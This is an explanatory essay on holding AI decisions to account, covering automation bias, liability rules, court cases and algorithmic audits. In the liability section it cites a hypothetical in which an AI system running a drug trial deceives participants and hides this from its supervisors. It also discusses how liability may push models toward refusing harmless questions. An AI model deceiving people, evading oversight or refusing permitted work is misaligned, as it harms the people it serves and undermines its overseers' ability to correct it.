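People tend to say what their audience wants to hear when they know what that is. An overseer at the benefits agency who knows that the manager dislikes overrides can please the manager by signing. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defence, so an overseer who first hears of a review after signing 400 refusals has a motive to defend all 400.

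An agency can judge overseers by whether their decisions turn out right (outcome accountability) or by how they reached them (process accountability). Lerner and Tetlock report that outcome accountability can make people stick with a failing course of action, while process accountability encourages them to weigh the evidence more evenly. Process accountability is also fairer to an overseer who checked everything and was unlucky. But the agency has to choose the right process to reward. If it only records whether overseers opened each document, they may open the documents without reading them.

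*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested how accountability affects people working with a machine. Participants performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They could show automation bias by missing a problem because the aid didn't report it, or by following a wrong instruction from the aid despite better evidence. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less of this bias.

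The result is encouraging, but a short simulation is very different from months of watching a system that almost never fails. Vasquez already risked losing her job, since Uber's policy made using a phone while operating a vehicle grounds for dismissal, and the company had dismissed nine of the 18 operators it caught. The threat did not stop her, perhaps because managers so rarely checked. She had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a reward for her overall performance.

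After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also changed the software, and in Uber's simulation of the crash, the updated car braked in time to avoid Herzberg. Uber had made these changes by December 2018, nearly two years before prosecutors charged Vasquez, so her prosecution can't have caused them.

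Asking people for reasons may improve their oversight even without a threat of punishment. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students who had to justify each decision accepted fewer bad suggestions from an AI model, although they faced no punishment for accepting them.

### When following the machine is easier to defend

The threat of blame can also make people defer to a system when they have good reason not to. An overseer who follows a wrong recommendation can defend the decision by pointing to the system's record, which is easier than explaining why they overrode a correct one.

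An experiment with mock jurors suggests that this fear is reasonable. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist whom a patient had sued for missing something on a scan. In one version, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 56% if no AI was involved and 50% if the AI had missed it too. When participants learned that half of the AI's alerts were false alarms, support for the patient whose bleed the AI had detected fell from 73% to about 50%.

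A radiologist who knew about these results might report everything the AI flags, including findings they believe are false alarms. That would protect the radiologist but could send healthy patients for unnecessary tests. However, the study measured jurors' reactions, not whether radiologists behave this way.

Suppose the benefits agency investigates half of all wrong overrides but only one in twenty wrong approvals, because overrides stand out in its records. An overseer disagrees with the system about 100 claims of a type that overseers judge well, and is right about 80 of them.

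| | Errors left | Investigations of the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the system every time | 80 | 4 |
| Overrides it every time | 20 | 10 |

Following the system leaves four times as many errors as not following it, but leads to fewer than half as many investigations. Overseers who want to avoid trouble will therefore approve the system's output, and harsher penalties would only give them more reason to do so.

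In most disagreements the system is more likely to be right, so deferring to it is sensible anyway. For claims like these 100, the agency could remove the incentive to defer by checking approvals as thoroughly as overrides. If it investigated half of the errors of each kind, following the system would lead to 40 investigations and overriding it would lead to 10.

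## Can liability for developers and companies replace an accountable decider?

The law can make a company pay for the harm its AI system does, instead of penalising the overseer. The company can be liable even if nobody there made the decision and no individual deserves blame. A company that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to prevent them.

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that advanced AI creates a negative externality, a cost that one party's activity imposes on outsiders, because developers take risks that other people bear. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, can shift that cost back to the developers.

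### Putting a price on a risk

Suppose that a company's AI system has a 2% chance of causing a $1 billion harm, and that a $2 million precaution would halve that chance. The expected harm (its probability times its size) would fall from $20 million to $10 million. The precaution saves five times what it costs, so the company ought to take it. If the company would have to pay for the whole harm, taking the precaution is also in its own interest. If victims could never sue, the company would save nothing by spending the $2 million.

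Under this arrangement, no official has to choose the precaution. Weil considers this an advantage over detailed regulation, because government agencies know less about the most advanced models than the companies that train them. But a company's incentives depend on which of several possible rules determines when it has to pay.

### What the victim has to prove

Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test that compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. By that test, skipping the $2 million precaution is careless. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays if a defect in its product caused harm. Under strict liability, a company can have to pay even if it wasn't careless and its product had no defect.

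Enterprise liability is the principle that a business that profits from an activity should pay for the accidents the activity causes. In *Powell v Fall* (1880), an English case about a traction engine whose sparks burned a haystack, the court reasoned that an owner who profits from a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and that a machine that can't earn enough to cover that damage should not be running.

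| Rule | Effect on care | Effect on how much of the activity is undertaken | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Encourages the precautions a court would expect | Weak, because a careful company doesn't pay for the remaining harm | Harm, carelessness, and that the carelessness caused the harm |
| Product liability | Encourages makers to find and remove defects | Moderate, because makers pay only for defective products | Harm, a defect, and that the defect caused the harm |
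| Strict liability | Encourages any precaution that saves more than it costs | Strong, because the company pays for the remaining harm too | Harm, and that the activity caused it |
| Enterprise liability | Similar to strict liability, across the whole business | Strong | Harm, and that it arose from the business's activity |

Proving that carelessness caused a harm can be difficult. In the example, the precaution would have prevented only half of the accidents, so a victim who had to show that it would more likely than not have prevented theirs would narrowly fail. AI makes this harder because nobody may be able to trace how a missing safety test led to a particular output. Weil has used this difficulty to argue for strict liability.

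In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which defends negligence, Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), an American appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it made a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident then happened, that is enough to find that the negligence caused it. Under that rule, the victim in the example could win.

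Ramakrishnan would also make carelessness easier to prove when a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide. A jury could treat the malfunction alone as enough evidence of carelessness to find against the developer. This would help victims who can't get the company's internal information or find an independent expert, since many experts have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access.

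The claimant who was refused benefits has a different problem, because negligence law usually doesn't compensate purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan proposes an exception for AI agents that do what would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, such as defrauding a customer. Counting a gift as income is neither, so the claimant would still depend on the appeal tribunal.

### Being careful and doing less

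A truck driver who takes a long, scenic route to the shops puts more pedestrians at risk than one who takes the short route. A court would rarely find the choice of route negligent if the driver drove carefully. Under strict liability, the driver would have to weigh the view against the cost of the extra accidents.

Suppose the company in the example expects to earn $5 million from its system. Under negligence, it spends $2 million on the precaution, keeps $3 million and owes nothing for the 1% risk that remains. Under strict liability, it would also pay $10 million on average for that risk, so it would have an expected loss of $7 million and would not release the system.

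Whether that is a good result depends on who else benefits. If the system benefits only the company, society is $7 million better off without it. If users and others also get $20 million of benefits that the company can't charge for, society loses $13 million when the company withholds the system. Ramakrishnan thinks general-purpose AI models often produce such benefits. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses might train its model to refuse too many harmless questions.

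Weil proposes that governments pay for these benefits through grants, tax credits and prizes, so that developers still bear the full cost of the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that even a generously subsidised developer would want its model to refuse the question about doses, because answering exposes the developer to liability and it keeps the subsidy if the model refuses. This is a good objection to strict liability for information that someone misuses. It has less force when an AI agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, since few people benefit from that.

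In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that negligence can't apply to the decision to release a dangerous model, because a court can't identify a precaution the developer should have taken if nobody knows how to prevent that type of failure. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless, and cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead said that they took reasonable care.

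Strict liability can also distort choices if it applies only to AI. Suppose the benefits agency had to pay $500 for each wrong decision. Its caseworkers' 8,000 errors would cost $4 million a year and the AI system's 3,000 would cost $1.5 million, so the agency would have a reason to use the system. If the agency had to pay only for the system's errors, it would save $1.5 million a year by going back to its less accurate caseworkers.

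### When the company cannot pay

If the company with the $2 million precaution had only $100 million to lose, the $1 billion harm would bankrupt it, and the victims would never collect the other $900 million. Cutting the probability of harm by one percentage point would therefore save the company only an expected $1 million, so it would skip the precaution. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the company more than it cost only if the company had more than $200 million to lose.

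A negligence rule gives such a company a better incentive, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If the company has $150 million to lose, the $2 million precaution saves it only $1.5 million in expected losses under strict liability, since it would still go bankrupt if the harm occurred. Under negligence, the precaution removes the whole 2% chance of bankruptcy, which is worth $3 million, so the company takes it. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence helps a company's lawyers argue for safety, because they can tell executives that good testing might save the company in court.

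This argument assumes that courts can reliably recognise reasonable care. Victims would also receive nothing if the careful company's system caused the harm anyway, whereas under strict liability they would share $150 million.

Compulsory insurance could improve both incentives and compensation. If the law required the company to insure against the full $1 billion, a fair premium would be about $20 million without the precaution and $10 million with it. The company would save $10 million in premiums by spending $2 million on the precaution, even if it had few assets. Weil proposes requiring more cover for systems with more dangerous capabilities, and values insurers as cautious outsiders who could refuse to cover a reckless developer. But an insurer that can't tell whether a company has taken the precaution has to charge the same premium either way. And no insurer could cover a catastrophe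 costing trillions of dollars.

For harms too large to insure, Weil proposes that courts respond to near misses by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system that runs a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, so it awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages.

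Applied to the company with $100 million, the proposal works as follows:

1. The company can't pay $900 million of the possible harm. The expected loss that victims could never recover is 2% of this, or $18 million, without the precaution, and $9 million with it.
2. After a near miss, a court adds that sum to the victims' compensation.
3. If a near miss is certain to happen, the precaution saves the company $9 million in punitive damages, plus the $1 million it saved already. That equals the full $10 million of expected harm that the precaution prevents.
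4. If the chance of a near miss is only one in ten, the precaution saves $900,000 in expected punitive damages, or $1.9 million in all. The company skips it again.

A court could make up for the rarity of near misses by multiplying the award by ten, but $180 million is more than the company has. Weil accepts that the proposal works badly if developers expect few near misses. The proposal would also require a change in American law, which normally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Courts are wary of punitive awards many times larger than the compensation, and in the drug trial the ratio is 200 to 1.

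### Would companies stop looking for risks?

Ramakrishnan's most serious warning is that any form of liability can discourage companies from testing their systems for dangers. If a company runs a test and finds a danger, the results are evidence that the system can cause harm and that the company knew. Someone who is later hurt can use those results to prove their case and seek punitive damages. A company that never ran the test would have less evidence to hand over. This is especially worrying for advanced AI, because society depends on developers to discover many of its risks.

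The same incentive can affect how a developer releases a model. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer's records may show that a hacker used it in an attack, but if anyone can download the model, victims may never be able to prove which model the hacker used. Publishing the model for download can therefore reduce the developer's legal risk even though it is the more dangerous way to release it. Under negligence, the developer must at least consider that a jury might find this choice careless, but under strict liability it has no need to, because liability doesn't depend on carelessness.

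Weil's 2024 essay, which predates this warning, suggests a partial answer. A strictly liable company pays even for harm it didn't know about, so it gains by finding and fixing faults before anyone is hurt. Negligence liability mostly rewards companies for adopting well-established precautions. A company that needs insurance must also persuade an insurer that its system is safe, which is difficult without test results.

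However, evidence that a company knew of a danger can increase damages under strict liability too. Weil's near-miss awards could make the problem worse, because a developer that had estimated the chance of a catastrophe would have supplied the figure a court needs to calculate the award.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on companies that failed to investigate or disclose a harm, but doubts that this would be enough. The article concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks in advance and give independent people the power to check that they do. In 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, but has since changed position because highly dangerous capabilities, which were absent then, are now emerging.

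### "The AI did it" in California

Under California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue in a civil case that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* presents the law as a corollary of the IBM page: if computers can't be accountable but make decisions anyway, accountability moves to the people who built, modified or deployed them.

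Supporters pointed to Air Canada, whose chatbot promised customers discounts that didn't exist. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it.

The law changes less than it might seem to. Defendants may still present evidence about whether they caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and whether someone else was at fault. TechNet, an industry group, feared that the law would create strict liability. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, denied this and noted that nobody seemed to have tried the forbidden defence in California.

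The second of these matters most for the responsibility gap. A developer can't argue that its system acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the system did, which was Matthias's point. The committee's May 2025 analysis suggested that the bill would rule out this argument, but the final text, amended that September, expressly allows evidence about foreseeability.

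### Europe's product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned.

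The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, which are the harms that automated decisions about benefits, loans and jobs are most likely to cause. The directive would therefore not help the claimant whose benefits the agency refused.

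A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to sue under national negligence laws, which can cover some of the omitted harms. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had caused the system's output. The European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

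In October 2026, members of the Parliament disagreed about reviving the directive. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the Act mainly sets obligations for companies and does not give victims a right to compensation. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* describes an earlier joint request from a centre-right member and a Socialist to bring the directive back, so the division is not purely between parties.

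### Google answers for a sentence nobody wrote

German courts have applied older law to some of these harms. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over the AI summaries that appear above its search results. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that the summaries linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps because the system had confused the companies with unrelated businesses.

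Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. German law generally makes a search engine liable for a page it links to only after someone has reported an obvious violation. The court held that summaries are different because the system writes new text, which in this case included claims found in none of the linked pages. It treated the summaries as Google's own statements because Google had introduced the system and alone could influence its output. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court also reasoned that victims of machine-generated false statements would otherwise have no legal remedy.

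No employee had decided to call the publishers dishonest, but the court still held Google responsible. The provisional order forbids Google to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but does not award damages. Security Management reported that Google planned to appeal. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists similar decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm decision can be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

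TCI Law warns that Google could avoid liability by making its system say nothing negative about any company, which would leave someone who asked whether a suspicious email was a scam without a useful answer. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability implies that it would lead to the same kind of excessive caution.

### Moving liability away from the person in the seat

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for how an authorised car behaves while driving itself, so that a driver isn't blamed for what the car does. During that time, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as dangerous driving, but must take over if the car gives enough warning. Anyone the car injures can claim from its insurer under an earlier law, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

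The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, which partly counters the incentive to hide risks. The Act's immunity would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, because it covers authorised cars and not prototypes that still need a safety driver. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

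The US Congress has not passed a general law on AI liability. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

A more detailed proposal comes from an advocacy group in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill that legislators can adopt. It would make developers strictly liable if their models cause any of the following, in a single event or over twelve months:

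- at least 100 deaths;
- at least 500 serious injuries;
- at least $1 billion of property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The bill covers only general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are capable of catastrophic harm. It exempts deployers, universities and end users, and cancels contracts that force them to cover the developer's losses. This would prevent developers from deflecting blame by contract. A developer that published its model for download would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving the model.

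The bill's high thresholds protect small companies and ordinary software, but victims of an accident that killed 99 people and did little other damage would have to rely on existing law. A wrongly refused benefits claim is far outside the bill's scope. The bill also applies strict liability to some harms that could bankrupt a developer, though Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives better incentives for such harms.

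### What money cannot supply

Liability can compensate victims and give companies an incentive to take care, even when no human made the decision. It is less effective at making companies explain their choices, and the rules that make compensation easiest tend to require the least explanation. Under strict liability, for example, the court may never ask why the company built or used the system as it did.

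In a negligence case, the court has to decide whether the company took reasonable care. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. A trial would require both sides to produce evidence about what the company knew and did. Ramakrishnan thinks such information is valuable but doubts it is fair to make people with strong claims bear extra costs to obtain it for everyone else.

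Many cases also end before a court examines the company's reasons. Ramakrishnan notes that Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five lawsuits over harm to teenagers. A settlement can pay a family sooner and spare them a trial, but no judge or jury decides whether the companies' explanations were good enough.

A company can also pay compensation without admitting wrongdoing, and the money may come from its insurer. Kiener holds that someone who contributed to a harm still owes the victim an answer after compensating them. The parents of the child in Kiener's lorry example would probably not accept an insurance payment in place of hearing from the driver.

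Reasons can have practical value too. Suppose the benefits agency's insurer sends the claimant $3,000 for the missing payments without explanation. The claimant doesn't know whether the agency now accepts that a gift isn't income, or whether another gift next year will stop the payments again.

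## Can audits and impact assessments hold a system to account?

Paying one claimant doesn't show whether the system makes the same mistake with other people. Someone has to examine many decisions together to find that out. An algorithmic audit does this by comparing a system, or the way an organisation uses it, with stated criteria.

Suppose that 79,000 of the benefits agency's 100,000 claimants qualify for money, and the AI system wrongly refuses 1,000 of them. It refuses 685 of the 68,500 who were born in the country (1%) and 315 of the 10,500 who were born abroad (3%), perhaps because people born abroad more often receive money from relatives. An overseer who reviews 400 typical claims will see about three wrong refusals of people born in the country and one of a person born abroad. Even an overseer who recognised all four errors would have no reason to suspect that the system treats people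 born abroad worse. An auditor who compared the two groups' yearly rates would see that the system wrongly refuses people born abroad three times as often.

### Auditing the benefits agency

An audit of the agency could have six steps:

1. The auditor sets the scope. "Is the system biased?" is too vague to test, so the auditor asks whether the system wrongly refuses eligible people born abroad more often than other eligible people.
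2. The auditor fixes the criteria before seeing any results. For example, the system fails if one group's rate of wrong refusals is clearly more than 1.25 times the other's.
3. The agency gives the auditor access to past claims, the system's decisions and a working copy of the system.
4. The auditor runs the tests.
5. The auditor reports the results to someone who can act on them.
6. The agency provides a remedy, and the auditor later checks that it worked.

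For the fourth step, suppose investigators establish the correct answer for randomly chosen claims until they have found 2,000 eligible people in each group. The system wrongly refused 20 of those born in the country and 60 of those born abroad. If the system treated both groups alike, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 audits.

To find the correct answer for each claim, the investigators might have to phone claimants and ask who sent each payment. Caseworkers get 8% of claims wrong, so relying on their answers instead would hide a difference between 1% and 3%. At an hour a claim, the calls would take three people about a year.

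The choice of criteria can also determine whether a system passes an audit. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a group's selection rate is suspicious if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's. The system approved 97% of eligible people born abroad and 99% of other eligible people. The first rate is 98% of the second, so the system would pass, even though it wrongly refused eligible people born abroad at three times the rate of the others.

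### Who should do the auditing?

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) argue for internal audits, which an organisation's own employees carry out before it releases a product. They divide the work into scoping, mapping who is building the system and how it could fail, collecting documents, testing, and reflecting on the results. Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models that companies hide from outsiders as trade secrets. They can also recommend abandoning a product before it harms anyone, whereas outside audits usually come after release. An internal auditor at the benefits agency's contractor might notice that the training data labelled every large payment as income.

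But internal auditors report to the managers whose product they criticise. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) say that Google dismissed researchers from an internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. They add that internal audits tend to address the concerns of regulators and customers rather than those of other people a system affects. For example, a developer of policing software thinks first about the police who buy it.

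Hiring an outside firm doesn't remove this conflict of interest if the organisation chooses and pays the firm. *Outsider Oversight* collects evidence on this from other industries. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the factories they inspected did. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to pick a lenient one. Across nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before.

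AI companies have also restricted what outside auditors can see. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation for only one of its assessments. The auditor did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. Raji and colleagues think an outside audit may be no better than an internal one if the audited company picks the auditor, sets the scope and does not have to act on the results.

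They therefore suggest that a regulator choose the auditors or that a central fund pay them, with a public board to set standards and discipline bad auditors. Independent auditors also need standards and training. One study found that food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more consistent. Replacing auditors regularly would keep them from growing too friendly with a company, but each new auditor has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

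### Canada's questionnaire

An audit measures how a system performs against set criteria. An impact assessment sets out, before deployment, whom the system might harm and what the organisation will do about it. Canada requires its federal departments to complete an impact assessment for each automated decision system. This requirement resembles Green's proposal that agencies justify a system before using it, but without the public vote.

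The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire whose score places a system at one of four impact levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. If the benefits agency were a Canadian department, its officials would answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, including how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed. They would answer another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, about what the department had done to reduce the risk. If the department scored at least 80% on the second set, the tool would take 15% off its risk score.

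Under the 2024 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a level II system could decide without direct human involvement, while at level III a human had to make the final decision. A single point could determine which rule applied. Suppose the officials' answers give a risk score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts the system at level III. If they also score 62 points for reducing the risk, just over 80% of the points available, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to level II. With 61 points, it would stay at level III.

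The department fills in the questionnaire itself, and officials who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for questions about reducing risk, since the department gets no credit for what it can't confirm, but on questions about the risk itself it means that officials score unknown risks as low. For example, if the contractor won't say whether its system keeps learning after release, they have to pick the answer that scores lowest for risk.

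Some outside checks exist. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, systems at level II or above need peer review, and the 2024 directive required departments to publish at least a summary of the review before using the system. Departments must also publish the impact assessment and update it when the system changes, so a journalist or claimants' group could compare the department's predictions with what later happened.

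### Who decides what counts as harm?

Peer reviewers can check the agency's answers, but someone has already decided which questions to ask. Watkins, Moss and colleagues, in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, call this an ethical choice because it puts some people's concerns ahead of others'. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, warn that when organisations make that choice, assessors may define "impacts" as figures the organisation finds easy to understand but that are far from the harms people experience. The benefits agency might record a wrong refusal as "average delay in payment: 41 days" when it led to the claimant's eviction. Metcalf and colleagues want the people affected to help define the impacts, alongside several kinds of expert.

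An audit that checks only how accurately a system predicts its chosen measure can miss racial bias. American health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, which stood in for how ill they were. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

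The law professor Andrew Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), explains why regulators can't take over impact assessments from companies. Only the people building a system know enough about it to assess it early, so the law has to rely on their cooperation, and companies may reduce the assessment to routine compliance. Selbst still thinks assessments are worth requiring, because regulators can learn from the documents how companies make choices about these systems and then write better rules. This would benefit future policy but do little for a claimant whom the agency has already refused.

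### New York City's hiring audits

New York City was the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on such software must have it audited every year, post the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Two employers can use identical software, and the one that gives more weight to interviews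 may be exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below the four-fifths threshold. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The city's law doesn't forbid biased software, but publishing a bad result could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency sue under other laws. *Null Compliance* puts the highest fine for ignoring the city's law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. Ramakrishnan warned that liability discourages companies from looking for dangers, and here it seems to discourage them from publishing what they find.

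The city hasn't enforced the law well either. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller, who checks how public bodies perform. The city department in charge had found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the department. The department has agreed to follow most of the comptroller's recommendations.

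New York City has had trouble keeping track of its own AI systems too. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory of them three years after an earlier state audit. A city spokesperson said that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but the city relies on its agencies to report what they use, and nobody can audit a system that an agency forgets to list.

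### After the system goes into use

A system that passes an audit may perform badly somewhere else or get worse later. Epic, an American maker of hospital records software, sold hospitals a model that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on the records of about 27,700 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, while Epic had reported at least 76%.

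Epic had tested the model, and hospitals had doctors who could ignore its alerts. Neither safeguard measured how many cases the model was missing at a particular hospital. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) discusses this model and the cost-based algorithm, and argues that organisations often leave it unclear who must monitor and correct clinical AI. A hospital may assume that the developer is watching for errors, but the developer can't see which patients later fell ill.

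Repeated audits can catch problems that a single one misses. According to Raji and colleagues, it took recurring audits to show that Facebook's advertising system was still discriminating in job and housing adverts after the company had said it would stop.

### Auditing frontier developers

Governments have begun to require audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which will require large developers of such models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Illinois is the first American state to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

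A federal arrangement will start sooner, but it is voluntary, so a developer that abandons it may face only criticism. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. The evidence from other industries also gives reason to worry about companies hiring their own auditors.

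Even a rigorous audit of a developer would reveal little about the benefits agency's system. The agency's contractor might build that system on one of these companies' models, then add its own instructions and its own definition of income. An auditor who examined the original model's safety would not see whether the finished system counts a gift as income.

### When someone else holds the evidence

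The agency's own auditor might not see it either. Piernot and Jankov (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that the organisation with a legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Its logs may record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, instructions or threshold used. Suppose the contractor updates its model in June and a tribunal asks in September about a refusal from April. If nobody kept the old version, rerunning the claim shows only what the new one would have decided.

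New York's law makes this problem worse by placing duties on employers. Most of them lease their software, and the vendors hold the training data and technical details an auditor needs. Canada dealt with the problem through its contracts. Its 2024 directive required a department using proprietary software to obtain every released version. The government also had to keep the right to test the system for an audit or a court case, and to let outsiders test it.

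Developers often object that this would expose trade secrets. Raji and colleagues reply that every established type of audit they studied gives auditors some access to confidential information. The US standards agency, for example, tests companies' facial recognition software through a custom interface that protects the underlying models. The benefits agency's auditor could similarly test thousands of invented claims, changing only who sent a payment, without seeing the contractor's code. But the auditor might need the code or the training data to learn why the system made a mistake.

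Auditors also have to be able to trust the records. Kroll (2020) argues in *Accountability in Computer Systems* that records must describe what a system did, and that anyone relying on them must be able to tell that nobody has changed them. Publishing the code isn't enough, because an official could rerun a fair lottery program until a friend won and announce only that draw. To guard against tampering, an agency could send the national audit office a digital fingerprint of its records each day, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. This wouldn't reveal records that were false from the start. Kroll adds that records do little for accountability if nobody acts on them.

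An organisation may also avoid giving an account by withdrawing the system. Britain's Home Office used a tool to sort visa applications, and said the tool only allocated applications to staff and did not decide them. *When is a decision automated?* reports that the Home Office promised in August 2020 to stop using the tool, before a court could hear a challenge to it. The full details of how the tool worked are still unknown, and the people it had already affected never learned how it had sorted them.

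### Who is the forum, and what does the claimant get?

The three most developed arrangements differ in how well they fit Bovens's definition of accountability.

| | Who receives the account | What they can examine | Who can impose consequences | What a person wrongly turned down gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Managers | The system, its data and design documents | Managers, who can cancel the product | Nothing directly |
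| New York City's hiring law | The public and a city department | A summary of selection rates | The department, through fines | A notice and a published report, but no right to sue under this law |
| Canada's directive (2024 text) | The Treasury Board and the public | The published assessment and, for an audit or investigation, the system itself | The Treasury Board, against departments or individual officials | An explanation of the refusal at higher impact levels, and existing routes of appeal |

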